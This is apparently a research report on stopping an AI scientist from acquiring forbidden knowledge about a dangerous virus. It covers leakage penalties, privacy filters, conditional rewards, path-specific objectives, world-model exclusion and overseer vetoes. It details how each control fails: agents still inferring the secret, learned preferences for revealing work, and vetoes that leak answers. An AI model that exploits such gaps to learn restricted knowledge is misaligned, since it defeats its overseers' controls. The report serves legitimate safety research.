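The number λ is a price. At λ = 4, each bit about the forbidden question cancels four bits about the permitted one. (All the figures for viruses in this section are own working, unless they come from a named example.)

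The penalty removes some incentives that the reward mask left in place. For example, once λ reaches about 0.5, the agent no longer gains by testing the third virus to make sense of the wastewater, because two wastewater tests score higher. The penalty also breaks the tie between the adjacent experiment on the harmless virus and the remote one on the plant virus. At λ = 4, the remote experiment still scores 1.16, while the adjacent one scores 1.16 − 4 × 0.245 = 0.18.

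### Crude experiments can score worse than precise ones

The penalty has a stranger effect on how thoroughly the agent studies the harmless virus. The table uses the original example, where P and F have a correlation of 0.6.

| Work on the harmless virus | Bits about P | Bits about F | Score at λ = 4 | Score at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One crude test (error variance 1) | 0.50 | 0.143 | −0.07 | −0.93 |
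| One good test (error variance 0.25) | 1.16 | 0.245 | +0.18 | −1.29 |
| 4 good tests | 2.04 | 0.298 | +0.85 | −0.94 |
| 20 good tests | 3.17 | 0.317 | +1.90 | 0.00 |
| 100 good tests | 4.32 | 0.321 | +3.04 | +1.11 |

The crude test leaks the least, yet at λ = 4 it is the only option that scores below zero. An agent that must choose between the two single tests picks the one that reveals more about F. This happens because work on P can reveal at most 0.32 bits about F, so the total penalty cannot exceed 0.32λ, while the gain on P has no limit. The agent incurs most of the penalty on the first test, and each repeat adds little to it.

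The effect also depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose only crude tests are available and λ is 4. An agent that plans one test ahead expects a loss of 0.07 and never starts, while one that plans three tests ahead expects a gain of 0.09 and runs all three.

Offering the plant virus as a clean alternative delays the leakage but doesn't prevent it. At λ = 4, an agent that looks one step ahead and can choose freely between the plant virus and the harmless one starts with four tests on the plant virus. A fifth would add only 0.15 bits, while a test on the harmless virus is worth 0.18, so the agent switches. The next test on the harmless virus is worth 0.29, because most of the leakage has already happened, and the agent runs four in a row before it returns to the plant virus.

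If λ is raised to 10, the agent no longer gains from small amounts of work on the harmless virus, but it still gains from a programme of more than 20 tests. Stopping a laboratory that can run 100 tests would require a λ above 13.5. In the yes-or-no version of the example, where settling P gives 1 bit about P and 0.53 about F, any λ above 1.9 is enough. In both cases the agent then does no work on the harmless virus, just as if the query mask covered that virus too.

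### A cap instead of a price

Operators could instead set a limit on I(F;Y). In the example, a limit of 0.24 bits would rule out even one good test, and a limit of 0.33 bits would stop nothing. Operators would therefore need to know the true ceiling quite precisely to choose a useful limit. The limit would also have to apply to everything the agent has learned so far, since small leaks can combine into a large one.

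*Active Privacy-utility Trade-off Against a Hypothesis Testing Adversary* (Erdemir, Dragotti and Gündüz, 2021) studies a cap in a similar setting. A person shares sensor data with a company that should learn one fact about her but not another. At each step she chooses which of several sensors to share data from, and she stops sharing when the company's confidence in any value of the secret reaches a threshold.

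Their simulation had three sensors, all of which leaked. With a threshold of 65%, someone choosing sensors at random had to stop after three or four steps, while a trained policy lasted about 105. With a threshold of 95%, random choice lasted eight or nine steps and the trained policy about 780. Choosing experiments carefully can therefore make a leakage budget last much longer, but the budget still runs out. An AI scientist would then have to stop all permitted work that bears on F, and its refusal to continue could itself be informative.

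Erdemir and colleagues also trained a policy whose reward was mutual information with the useful fact, which made it closer to an information-seeking agent. At the 95% threshold, it had to stop after about 485 steps. They conclude that the most informative actions also reveal more about the secret.

Another weakness of a cap on mutual information is that it limits leakage only on average and doesn't necessarily prevent someone from detecting the true secret (Erdemir, Dragotti and Gündüz, 2022, *Active Privacy-Utility Trade-off Against Inference in Time-Series Data Sharing*). Suppose an experiment reveals a yes-or-no secret completely one time in a hundred and otherwise reveals nothing. Its expected leakage is 0.01 bits, which almost any cap would allow.

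There is still a good argument for measuring leakage in bits. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, prove that if the harm from a good guess about F has an upper limit, the average advantage an attacker gains from Y is at most a constant times the square root of I(F;Y). Low leakage therefore keeps any such harm low on average. Because of the square root, though, cutting the leakage to a hundredth lowers the bound only to a tenth.

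### The privacy funnel

Makhdoumi and colleagues use this measure to define what they call the privacy funnel. Someone holds data P that she is willing to share and a correlated secret F. She passes P through a random mapping and releases the result Y. Among all mappings that reveal at least R bits about P, the funnel selects the one that reveals the least about F:

minimise I(F;Y) subject to I(P;Y) ≥ R

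A permitted experiment that measures only P is also a mapping of this kind, because its result is a noisy version of P. Any limit on what the funnel can achieve therefore also applies to such experiments.

The local maxima of the penalised reward correspond to solutions of the funnel, and its local minima correspond to solutions of an older problem, the information bottleneck, which compresses P while keeping what it reveals about F. The funnel is hard to solve in general because it isn't convex, so a method that improves the mapping step by step can get stuck at a mediocre solution. Makhdoumi and colleagues' algorithm starts by releasing P in full, then merges possible outputs two at a time. It makes the best choice at each step but isn't guaranteed to find the best mapping overall.

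### Can the leakage be zero?

The strictest limit is I(F;Y) = 0, which privacy researchers call perfect privacy. *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* (Rassouli and Gündüz, 2017) examines how much one can reveal about P under this limit.

When P and F each have a finite number of answers, the probabilities form a matrix. Each column lists the probabilities of the answers to F given one answer to P. Useful information can be released with zero leakage if and only if the matrix has a nontrivial null space, meaning that probability can shift between the answers to P without changing the probabilities for F. This is always possible if P has more possible answers than F. It is impossible in the yes-or-no virus example, because the columns are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and any shift from one to the other changes the probabilities for F.

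Their first example, restated here in terms of viruses, shows how such a release works. Let P be the mechanism (A, B, C or D) that protects the harmless virus from drying, and let F be the answer to a yes-or-no question about the dangerous virus.

| Mechanism | Probability | Chance that F is "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% |
| B | 25% | 80% |
| C | 12.5% | 50% |
| D | 12.5% | 40% |

Before any experiment, the chance of "yes" is 46.25%. A filter between the laboratory and the agent receives the true mechanism and sends the agent one of three messages: "A or B", "A or C", or "B or D". When two messages would be true, the filter picks one at random. The odds are set so that the chance of "yes" stays at 46.25% after every message. The agent learns 0.906 bits about P and nothing about F, and no filter whose only input is P can reveal more about P while revealing nothing about F.

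Full knowledge of the mechanism would give the agent 1.75 bits about P and only 0.13 bits about F, and the filter withholds 0.84 of the permitted bits to protect the 0.13 forbidden ones (own working). The filter also has to give the same message every time the agent asks. If it chose a new message each time, the agent might get "A or B" and later "A or C", conclude that the answer is A, and lower its estimate for F to 30%.

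Many laboratory quantities are continuous, and for these the result can be worse. Rassouli and Gündüz prove that if P and F are jointly normal and correlated, anything derived from P alone that reveals something about P also reveals something about F. This is because F equals a multiple of P plus independent normal noise, so the agent's beliefs about F are a blurred copy of its beliefs about P. Normal blurring makes every detail fainter but never removes one completely, so two results that lead to the same beliefs about F must also lead to the same beliefs about P. For the survival times in the example, a zero-leakage rule therefore forbids every informative experiment on the harmless virus, even a crude one.

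### Almost no leakage, and almost no use

The theorem rules out zero leakage but not extremely small leakage. Suppose each survival time has a standard deviation of one day, and an instrument records the time of day at which the harmless virus becomes inactive, but not the date. If the instrument is accurate to a hundredth of a day, its reading gives 6.6 bits about P and leaks less than a billionth of a bit about F. At λ = 4, the reading scores more than twice as much as 100 good tests. But it would not improve the agent's best estimate of the survival time, because the number of whole days would still be unknown.

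Rassouli and Gündüz give a similar example in which the leakage is exactly zero. F has two possible answers. P is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 under one answer, and anywhere between 0 and 2 under the other. The digits of P after the decimal point then reveal nothing about F, but recording enough of them gives any desired number of bits about P. They remark that this makes mutual information a counterintuitive measure for continuous quantities.

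This is a problem for the penalised reward in particular. Without a penalty, an agent rewarded per bit of information has no special reason to prefer the time of day to the full survival time. The penalty gives it one, because the coarse part of P, which scientists usually care about, also carries the most information about F.

### A filter that knows the secret

The impossibility result applies to filters that see only P. If the filter also sees F, it can subtract the shared part and release

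P − 0.6F

This difference is uncorrelated with F and, because everything is normal, also independent of F. It still gives the agent −log₂ 0.6 = 0.74 bits about P. Rassouli and Gündüz prove more generally that for a positive correlation ρ, such a filter can release at least −log₂ ρ bits. For questions with finitely many answers, they show that such a filter can always release something unless F fully determines P.

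With this filter, the agent receives only the part of the harmless virus's survival time that is unrelated to the dangerous virus. That part shrinks as the two viruses have more in common, and at a correlation of 0.99 the filter releases only 0.01 bits. The filter also removes the mechanisms that the viruses share, which may be what the scientists most wanted to understand.

The filter must also contain the forbidden knowledge. Someone has to measure how long the dangerous virus survives and store the answer in a machine connected to the AI scientist, which creates the knowledge that the ban was meant to prevent. If nobody has measured F, the filter can't subtract it. An imperfect measurement still allows zero leakage, but it makes the output less useful. The release falls from 0.74 bits to 0.59 when the measurement of F has an error variance of 0.25, and to 0.16 when the variance is 4.

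A mistake about the correlation can do more damage. If the two viruses are unrelated, P contains no information about F and needs no filter. A filter that still subtracts 0.6F mixes F into harmless data, and anyone who knows the filter's rule gets 0.22 bits about F from the result.

### Hiding secrets in a large set of results

Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, offer a more hopeful result that applies even when the filter has no access to F. They split the dependence between two finite variables into principal inertia components. Each component corresponds to one feature of P, such as whether the answer is "yes", and gives the share of that feature's variance that is predictable from F. The components therefore range from 0 to 1, and the largest corresponds to the most predictable feature.

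The least predictable feature matters most for hiding F. Let δ be that feature's component, or zero if P has more possible answers than F. Calmon and colleagues prove that a useful release with zero leakage exists exactly when δ = 0, which agrees with the null-space condition, and that the lowest achievable ratio of leaked bits to useful bits is at most δ. In the yes-or-no example, P has only one feature, and its correlation with F is 0.8, so δ = 0.8² = 0.64.

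Suppose there are n independent pairs of viruses, each with its own permitted question and secret. The component for the whole collection is δⁿ. As long as δ is below 1, meaning that F doesn't completely determine every feature of P, adding pairs can make the leakage per useful bit as small as one likes. With ten pairs, the ratio is at most 0.64¹⁰, or about 1.2%. Calmon and colleagues compare this to hiding a needle in a haystack.

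One release that achieves such a ratio reports only whether the number of "yes" answers among the ten harmless viruses is odd or even. This gives 1 bit about the harmless viruses and 0.008 bits about the dangerous ones, but a biologist probably wouldn't want to know it. A biologist would rather know how many of the ten answers are "yes", but that gives 2.7 bits about the harmless viruses and 0.75 bits about the dangerous ones, a ratio of 28%.

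Even the best choice of release has a limit. Calmon and colleagues show that the leakage is at least

I(P;Y) − H(P|F)

so once the agent has learned more about P than F leaves open, every further bit must also be a bit about F. For the ten pairs, H(P|F) is 4.7 bits in total. An agent that settles all ten permitted questions gains 10 bits and leaks 5.3, however cleverly it orders its experiments.

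Research also doesn't fit the condition of independent pairs well. Biologists study several viruses together because they expect the viruses to share mechanisms, and then the pairs aren't independent. The agent will often have many permitted facts that bear on a single secret, as in the example of the ten facts, and in that case more data increases the leakage.

*Data Disclosure under Perfect Sample Privacy* (2019) considers releases that describe a hidden feature of a whole dataset but reveal nothing about any single entry. Such releases suit a hospital that wants to publish a finding without exposing a patient. The operators of an AI scientist have nearly the opposite problem, because their secret is often a general fact that many entries share.

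### Who calculates the penalty?

A penalty, a cap and a filter all require someone to calculate I(F;Y) for each experiment, so that person must know how F affects or correlates with every possible result. The theory assumes this knowledge. Makhdoumi and colleagues, Calmon and colleagues, and Rassouli and Gündüz all assume a known joint distribution of P and F. Erdemir and colleagues assume in their theoretical results that both the person and the company know how likely each sensor is to give each reading for every value of the secret.

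For an AI scientist, that knowledge is hard to get, because measuring the correlation between P and F normally requires data about F. If the evaluator guesses that the correlation is 0.2 when it is really 0.6, the calculated leakage of one good test is 0.023 bits, a tenth of the true figure, and λ would have to be ten times as large to compensate. An evaluator who doesn't know about a connection applies no penalty to leakage through it.

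Calculating the penalty is also slow when the data are complicated. Erdemir and colleagues later used neural networks to estimate mutual information. *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (2026), which covers removing private details from text before sending it to an online language model, rejects such estimates for real-time decisions because they need fresh training for each dataset. An AI scientist that moves between fields would face the same problem with every new kind of experiment.

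Calmon and colleagues also assume that the release happens once and that the recipient has no other information about F. An AI scientist runs many experiments and has usually read a great deal beforehand. As with the two proteins, how much a result leaks can depend entirely on what the agent already knows. The evaluator therefore needs an accurate model of the agent's knowledge, as well as a model of the viruses.

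The model that calculates the penalty is itself dangerous to hold, because it encodes what each permitted result implies about F. Anyone who combines it with the permitted results can calculate the best available estimate of F. If the agent calculates its own penalty, it must keep F in its world model and update its beliefs about F after every experiment, which a model mask is supposed to prevent.

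## Can the agent be made indifferent to forbidden knowledge?

A penalty makes forbidden knowledge expensive. Operators could instead try to make it useless, by paying the agent for each experiment as if it already knew F:

reward = I(P;Y|F)

This conditional reward is the information that the result would give about P to someone who already knew F. (The reward and all the figures for viruses in this section are own working.)

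In the wastewater example with independent survival times, the agent under a reward mask first studied a third virus. That virus survives exactly as long as the dangerous one, so studying it revealed F, which helped the agent interpret the wastewater. Under the conditional reward, the reward for a wastewater test is 1.16 bits whether or not the agent has studied F, and the reward for testing the third virus is zero.

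| Two experiments | Conditional reward | Bits learnt about P | Bits learnt about F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third virus, then wastewater | 1.16 | 0.84 | 1.27 |
| Wastewater twice | 1.58 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The agent now runs two wastewater tests. It learns about a third as much about F as before, but it also learns only about half as much about P. Even one wastewater test leaks 0.42 bits about F.

That single wastewater test also gives the agent only 0.42 bits of information about P, although it earns a reward of 1.16 bits. A clean test of the harmless virus earns the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer the test whose result it can interpret. If the error variance of the wastewater test fell from 0.25 to 0.2, its reward would rise to 1.29 bits and the agent would always choose it. The agent would then learn 0.44 bits about P instead of the 1.16 it would learn from the clean test,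 and 0.44 bits about F instead of none. With a reward mask, the agent would choose the clean test.

By the chain rule, the conditional reward equals I(P,F;Y) − I(F;Y), which is the joint reward minus one bit for each bit leaked about F. When P and F have a correlation of 0.6, a clean test of the harmless virus therefore gives a reward of 0.92 bits instead of 1.16, and the agent mildly prefers the plant virus. The agent also has no reason to look F up in a library, whereas a reward mask would have given it one.

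### When the best experiment depends on the secret

Knowing F is useless to the agent in these examples because the same experiment is best whatever F is. In other cases, the best experiment depends on F. Suppose P is a yes-or-no question about the harmless virus, and the only samples are contaminated with the dangerous one. Test A gives the right answer if the dangerous virus dies when it dries out (F = 0), and test B gives the right answer if it survives (F = 1). A test that doesn't work returns a random answer.

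If the agent chooses blindly, it has a 50% chance of picking the test that works, so its expected conditional reward is 0.5 bits. If it learns F first, it can pick the working test and earn 1 bit. With time for ten tests and plenty of similar questions, an agent that always chooses blindly earns 5 bits on average, while one that uses the first test to learn F and the other nine to answer permitted questions earns 9.

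*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives a simpler case of the same kind. A player wins one unit for correctly guessing how a fair coin landed. Seeing the coin first raises the player's expected winnings from 0.5 to 1, so the value of that information is 0.5.

Operators can't always detect this problem from a diagram of what affects what. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) analyse incentives with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect the agent's decision, the facts of the world and the agent's utility (its reward). They prove that a well-known test for the value of information is complete, meaning that if the diagram doesn't rule out that an observation is valuable, some decision problem with the same diagram makes it valuable. The wastewater test and the pair of tests A and B share a diagram, since in both cases F affects the result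 and the result affects the reward. Knowledge of F is worthless in one and worth half a bit per question in the other, so operators would need the probabilities to tell them apart.

One way to close the gap is to make the agent choose its experiments as if it did not know F. The agent would then pick blindly between A and B even if it knew which one worked. Knowing F could no longer raise its reward, but the agent would earn 5 bits from ten tests instead of the 10 it could have earned.

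Ignorance is also hard to imitate when other facts carry the same information. Carey describes a university that uses a program to predict applicants' grades and doesn't want race to influence the predictions. Withholding race from the program isn't enough if race affects which high school a student attends and the school affects the grade. In his example, the university has to withhold the high school too, so it loses a useful predictor.

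An AI scientist would similarly have to disregard permitted results that carry information about F. In the first virus example, finding that the protein helps the harmless virus raised the agent's belief that it helps the dangerous one to 90%. To keep that finding but act as if the probability of F were still 50%, the agent would have to give 50% weight to the possibility that the protein helps only the harmless virus. It originally gave that possibility 5%, so it would be choosing experiments to suit a world it considers unlikely.

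### Path-specific objectives

A less drastic approach lets the agent use what it knows but gives it no credit for changing what it knows. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops such a method for a different problem, in which an agent might use part of its environment as a means to an end. Its main example is a recommender system that earns more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable.

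Farquhar and colleagues call part of the environment delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and if deliberately influencing it can easily cause harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. Few people would trust a company to specify which beliefs its users should have, so Farquhar and colleagues try to remove the agent's incentive to influence those beliefs at all.

The incentive here is an instrumental control incentive, which Everitt and colleagues introduced. Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy, but one variable X takes the value that a different action would have given it. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over X if this would change the expected reward, whichever optimal policy the agent follows. In a problem with one decision, a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the action through X to the reward.

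A path-specific objective cuts that chain by scoring each action on its effect on the reward through all the other paths, with the delicate variable set to the value it would have had anyway. Designers can estimate this value by simulating a policy they trust, by using a rule for how the variable normally develops, or by assuming the variable keeps its present value. The estimate must not depend on the agent's action, because that would bring the incentive back.

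In a small example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates every plan as if the person will stay where they are, so it takes the long path. It will still use the short path if the person ends up in the river for some other reason.

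Applying this method to forbidden knowledge requires an analogy. An experiment changes the agent's knowledge of F but not F itself (how long the dangerous virus survives), so the delicate variable would have to be that knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues didn't design their method for an agent's own knowledge, and separating knowledge of F from knowledge of P may be impossible when one result provides both.

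If the analogy holds, the objective would remove the agent's incentive to learn F, because the agent would plan as if its knowledge of F will stay at its present level. In the example with tests A and B, it would see no benefit in using a test to learn F, so it would choose blindly and earn 5 bits from ten tests. It would not pretend to be ignorant of F if it learned F from someone else's report, and would pick the working test from then on.

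### Is forbidden knowledge stable?

A path-specific objective does not prevent side effects, so it makes an agent safe only if those side effects are unlikely to be harmful. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability. They compare a delicate but stable system to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places, but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet.

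Their main experiment shows what happens without stability. In a simulation built by other researchers, neural networks recommended ten types of article to ten types of user. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users grew more interested in whatever they were shown. At regular intervals, copies of the best-scoring networks replaced the worst. Farquhar and colleagues changed the score so that shifts in users' preferences did not raise it.

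This slowed but didn't stop the drift in preferences, and it didn't meaningfully reduce accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because simulated users always came to like what they saw. Accurate recommendations caused more because they showed users the same topics more often. Doing the permitted task well therefore changed users' preferences even when the system had no incentive to change them.

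Permitted research can reveal a secret in a similar way. Farquhar and colleagues note that finding ordinary behaviour that leads to a bad outcome proves a system unstable, whereas proving a system stable is an open problem. The earlier example of the three features shows instability in this way, because exact measurements of three suitably different harmless viruses reveal the secret, whatever the agent's reason for taking them.

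Other secrets are more stable. When the correlation is 0.6, work on P can never reveal more than 0.32 bits about F. The case with ten relevant facts among 100 is in between, because an agent that learns a random half of the facts typically learns only about a quarter of what all 100 reveal about F. Enough fumbling will open the puzzle box, and an AI scientist may do far more permitted research than people have done so far.

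Carey recommends a path-specific objective when the concern is deliberate manipulation. When any drift in a variable is a problem, intended or not, he recommends an impact measure, which penalises any movement of the variable away from a baseline. Operators who forbid F because it could help someone build a weapon are concerned with any drift, since the knowledge is just as dangerous if the agent acquired it by accident. Their impact measure would be a leakage penalty, which has the difficulties already described. Carey adds that an impact measure gives the agent a new reason to control the variable, to keep it near the baseline.

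Whether an effect counts as an incentive or a side effect can also depend on what the diagram treats as the agent. Carey discusses a program that scores each action by the reward it has learned to expect, then picks the action with the highest score. If the diagram treats the whole program as an agent pursuing reward, its influence on its future surroundings is instrumental. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest score, the same influence is a side effect. The program behaves identically in both cases, so calling a leak a side effect is not in itself reassuring.

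### Influence without an incentive

In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) argue that an agent may systematically push a variable in one direction as a side effect, even after its designers have removed the incentive to do so. They criticise a proposal in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) to reward a recommender system for the clicks it would get if users kept their original opinions.

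Armstrong and Gorman give the example of a mobile game that matches a new player against a stronger opponent with an expensive weapon. The new player loses, blames the defeat on the weapon and buys one. To remove the incentive to arrange such matches, a designer has the matching program predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the weapons had not changed.

The fix works when the choice is between a plain sword and a flashy, expensive sword that is no better. A match with either sword teaches the player how to use one, but only the match with the flashy sword changes the player's opinion. With opinions held fixed, the program predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword after either match, so it gains nothing by choosing the flashy one.

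It can fail if the expensive weapon is a mace. Losing to a mace changes the player's opinion of maces and also teaches the player how to use one. These two changes always occur together in the program's data, so the program can't determine which one leads to the purchase. If it attributes the purchase to skill, holding opinions fixed makes no difference, and the program keeps sending players to face the mace. More data might include a few players whose skill changed while their opinion stayed the same, but these players may be unusual. One might be an artist who buys the mace for its looks, and the program would then base its treatment of everyone on that artist.

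Carey and colleagues had warned that removing an incentive over one variable matters in practice only if no other variable acts as a proxy for it. In the comments under the post, researchers who developed the framework agreed that an agent could still influence a variable without an incentive to control it. They had added "instrumental" to their term for such an incentive to make this clearer. Armstrong replied that the danger was greater than this suggested, because the agent can learn to act as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

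The objection applies to an AI scientist that learns from experience which experiments yield high reward. Suppose that the experiments with the highest conditional reward in the past were usually about mechanisms that the harmless and dangerous viruses share. The agent could learn to favour shared mechanisms in general, and would then keep choosing work that reveals F even when other work would yield as much reward. Given matched pairs of experiments, it would show a preference for the ones that reveal F, although its reward doesn't favour them. An agent that calculates its reward exactly from a correct model wouldn't make this mistake.

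Indifference still has some value. In another comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post, Koen Holtman describes a program that suggests five posts in a row to a website visitor, who leaves after declining one. The visitor clicks on each cat post with a probability of 50%. The first panda post gets a click only 40% of the time, but anyone who clicks on it then clicks on every later panda post. Five panda posts would get 2 clicks on average and five cat posts about 0.97 (own working). If the program ignores the change in the visitor's opinion, it predicts only 0.66 clicks from pandas and shows cats. It no longer accepts fewer early clicks to change someone's mind, much as an indifferent AI scientist wouldn't use a test on F to improve its later results. But Holtman notes that if every available post changes opinions, opinions will change whichever posts the program chooses.

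### Treating the leak as an epistemic side effect

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) offers a way to address the remaining spillover. It defines an epistemic side effect as a change in what people or machines know or believe that isn't an explicit part of the system's objective. Such changes include false beliefs, lost knowledge and true beliefs that cause harm. For example, a virtual assistant correctly tells someone that a shopping mall is open during a pandemic, and he goes there and gets infected. Knowledge of F gained from permitted work is another true belief of this kind.

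The method evaluates a change in belief by its consequences. In the experiments, a robot cooks a meal in a simulated kitchen, which a person then uses. The robot receives an additional reward based on how well it expects the person to do, given what the person can and can't see. In one case, a cupboard contains expired food. If the robot leaves the door open, the person sees the food, eats it, gets sick and loses 8 points. A robot with an ordinary reward left the door open, as did one that assumed the person could see everything. The robot with the additional reward took an extra step to close it.

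For an AI scientist, this approach could distinguish harmful from harmless spillover, which a penalty per bit can't do. If 0.32 bits about F wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, the AI would have no reason to give up research to prevent the leak. But someone would have to predict what people might do with each piece of information. Klassen and colleagues specified the possible human policies for their kitchen example by hand. They also note that their method can't directly penalise a belief, only the losses that follow from it, and that beliefs are hard to observe.

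The robot could also hide the food without spoiling the meal, because closing the cupboard was a separate action. An AI scientist could leave its conclusions about F out of a report. But if it publishes an exact measurement of the harmless virus, anyone who knows how the two viruses are related can learn the same 0.32 bits about F. To withhold those bits, the agent would have to withhold part of what it found out about P.

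## Can the forbidden domain be kept out of the world model?

All the remedies so far leave F in the agent's world model, so permitted results still update its beliefs about the dangerous virus. A model mask would remove those beliefs.

*Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes an AI that does not model some part of reality, or models it only in a restricted way that limits how well it can predict. Ideally the AI would also not want to model that part, since an AI that can modify itself might otherwise remove the restriction. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to build this, and that the obvious difficulty is that most facts are linked to many others. It is hard to see how an AI could be excellent at predicting everything except what is in your basement, or be good at mathematics without ever knowing whether 333 is prime. It might have to avoid adding the digits of 333,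 because their sum, 9, shows that 333 is divisible by 9. It is also unclear what it should do if asked to multiply 3 by 100 + 10 + 1, which equals 333.

Yudkowsky suspects that many simple solutions would lead the AI to build something that isn't technically a model of the basement but plays the same role. *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem* (2022) calls such a substitute a conceptual Doppelgänger, which performs some of the same functions in a mind as the concept that an observer is looking for.

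### Leaving F out of the virus example

Sometimes F can be left out without any loss to the permitted research. (The virus figures in this section are this report's own calculations.) In the first example, two yes-or-no questions gave four hypotheses. An agent without F needs only two, that the protein helps the harmless virus or that it doesn't, each with a probability of 50%. Settling P still gives 1 bit, and every prediction about the harmless virus stays the same. The agent no longer has a belief about the dangerous virus, although other people can still learn about that virus from the agent's findings.

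The wastewater test is harder, because its result depends directly on F. Suppose P and F are independent, and the designers delete F so that the agent treats the wastewater test as a measure of P alone. Clean tests of the harmless virus and wastewater tests will then disagree by about the same amount every time. An agent that tries to predict well will subtract an offset from the wastewater results, and that offset represents F. After ten tests of each kind, the offset carries 2.2 bits of information about the dangerous virus. A mask that removes the reward for learning F might not cover the offset, so the agent could still earn reward for measuring it.

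The designers could restrict the model further by making the agent treat everything in the wastewater except P as fresh random noise in each test. The agent then can't learn an offset. But F is the same in every test, so it doesn't average out as noise would. After ten wastewater tests, the agent calculates that its estimate of P has an error variance of 0.11, but the true figure is 0.82, not much lower than the initial variance of 1.

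Yudkowsky concedes that a practical exclusion may only have to be good enough. It might not need to keep the AI totally ignorant of the excluded domain while leaving its predictions about everything else as good as possible. For example, if the laboratory has a clean test for the harmless virus, its operators could accept worse predictions about wastewater.

### Erasing knowledge from a neural network

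A neural network converts its inputs into patterns of internal activity, called representations. Information about F may be spread across these representations, and the network has no list of hypotheses from which someone can delete F. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) train a second network, the adversary, to predict a sensitive variable from the first network's representation. They train the first network to make the adversary fail while keeping the representation useful. The method is meant for constraints such as a law against decisions that favour a particular group or a rule against identifying information in data.

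For an AI scientist, the adversary would try to predict F, and training would change the representation to make that prediction worse. Erasing every trace of F could ruin the permitted work, so operators might choose a crude model of the forbidden domain that they know to be safe as a baseline, and erase only the information beyond it. An AI that does chemistry in a sealed box could then keep a simple model of the world outside the box without improving on it.

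The baseline determines how much permitted knowledge the agent can keep. When P and F are correlated at 0.6, erasing all information about F would prevent the agent from studying the harmless virus, just as a zero-leakage rule would. If the baseline allows 0.245 bits of information about F, the agent's best estimate of P can be, on average, at most as precise as it would be after one good test.

The adversary also needs examples with known answers, so operators would have to collect forbidden knowledge in order to erase it, as with the filter that needs access to F. The adversary covers only the questions its makers included. Training then favours whichever representation does best at the task without helping this particular adversary, and that representation might be a substitute for F that a stronger adversary could decode. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation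 Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method that removes the directions corresponding to unwanted concepts from a model's internal activity during fine-tuning. This method also requires finding the unwanted concepts first.

Operators could instead list what is allowed. They would censor everything the agent knows, for example by stopping it from predicting its own inputs, but exempt information about the permitted domain. A topic that nobody had thought of would be censored by default. But the operators would have to define the permitted domain with a set of data, which might imply a broader or narrower domain than they intended. If the data on the harmless virus include the shell structure that both viruses share, studying it still reveals information about the forbidden virus, but without that structure the agent loses much of the biology it was supposed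 to study.

A simple experiment could test how thoroughly such erasure removes knowledge. Researchers could train an image classifier on many animals while an adversary stops it from telling cats from dogs, then remove the adversary and measure how much extra training the classifier needs to learn the difference. If it needs very little, its knowledge of other animals already included most of what it needed to tell cats from dogs.

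### Deduction without new experiments

An agent can also learn by thinking. In the earlier example with three features, exact measurements of three harmless viruses determined how long the dangerous one survives, but a real agent won't know the answer until it solves three equations. In the earlier calculations, solving them provides zero bits of information, because the agent is assumed to see every consequence of its beliefs at once.

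Jago, in *Imagine the Possibilities*, criticises the standard approach, which treats information as a set of possible worlds, for implying that the logical consequences of what an agent knows can't inform it, when they often plainly do. *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* makes the related point that a rich predictive model can contain implicit information about the world whose consequences nobody can compute right away. A ban on forbidden experiments doesn't stop an agent from computing those consequences later.

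*Speculations on information under logical uncertainty* (TsviBT, 2016) suggests how to measure what an agent learns in this way. A predictor uses a list of results it already has, called the knowledge base, to assign probabilities to the results of calculations it hasn't run. The logical information that one calculation gives about another is the change in the predictor's probabilities for the second when the result of the first is added to the knowledge base.

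Suppose two hard, unrelated calculations each produce a 0 or a 1, and a third tests whether the two results differ. In ordinary information theory, the first result gives no information about the third, just as one protein gave none in the earlier example. But a predictor with limited time that learns the first result can spend all its time on the second calculation. In TsviBT's illustration, this raises its confidence in the right answer from 50% to 80%, which lowers the entropy of its prediction by 0.28 bits (own working).

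With this measure, an overseer could limit what the agent works out about F. The agent asks permission for each calculation, and the overseer, which is a better predictor than the agent, checks whether the result would improve its own predictions about F. If it wouldn't, the agent runs the calculation and the result enters the knowledge base. The hope is that if the overseer can't work out F from the knowledge base, the agent can't either. TsviBT doesn't think this works, and it could fail in several ways.

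Useful calculations tend to have many uses. A faster way to invert matrices would help with both the harmless virus and the dangerous one, so a strict overseer would veto it. The conflict is worse if the forbidden subject is the people the AI works for, because any search for a design they would accept reveals something about what they accept.

A veto can also reveal information. If the agent knows that exactly one of 100 equally likely calculations bears on F, a veto identifies it, giving the agent 6.6 bits of information about where to look. If the overseer examines the result before deciding, the veto may also reveal the answer. For example, a calculation might prove that the dangerous virus survives drying if this is true, and be inconclusive otherwise. An overseer that blocks only revealing results will block this one exactly when the virus survives.

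As the knowledge base grows, the overseer needs more time to read it, and with more time it may discover that results it has already approved jointly reveal F. TsviBT notes that with enough time the overseer could compute the forbidden answer itself. It would then have no uncertainty about the answer, so it would judge every calculation uninformative and approve them all.

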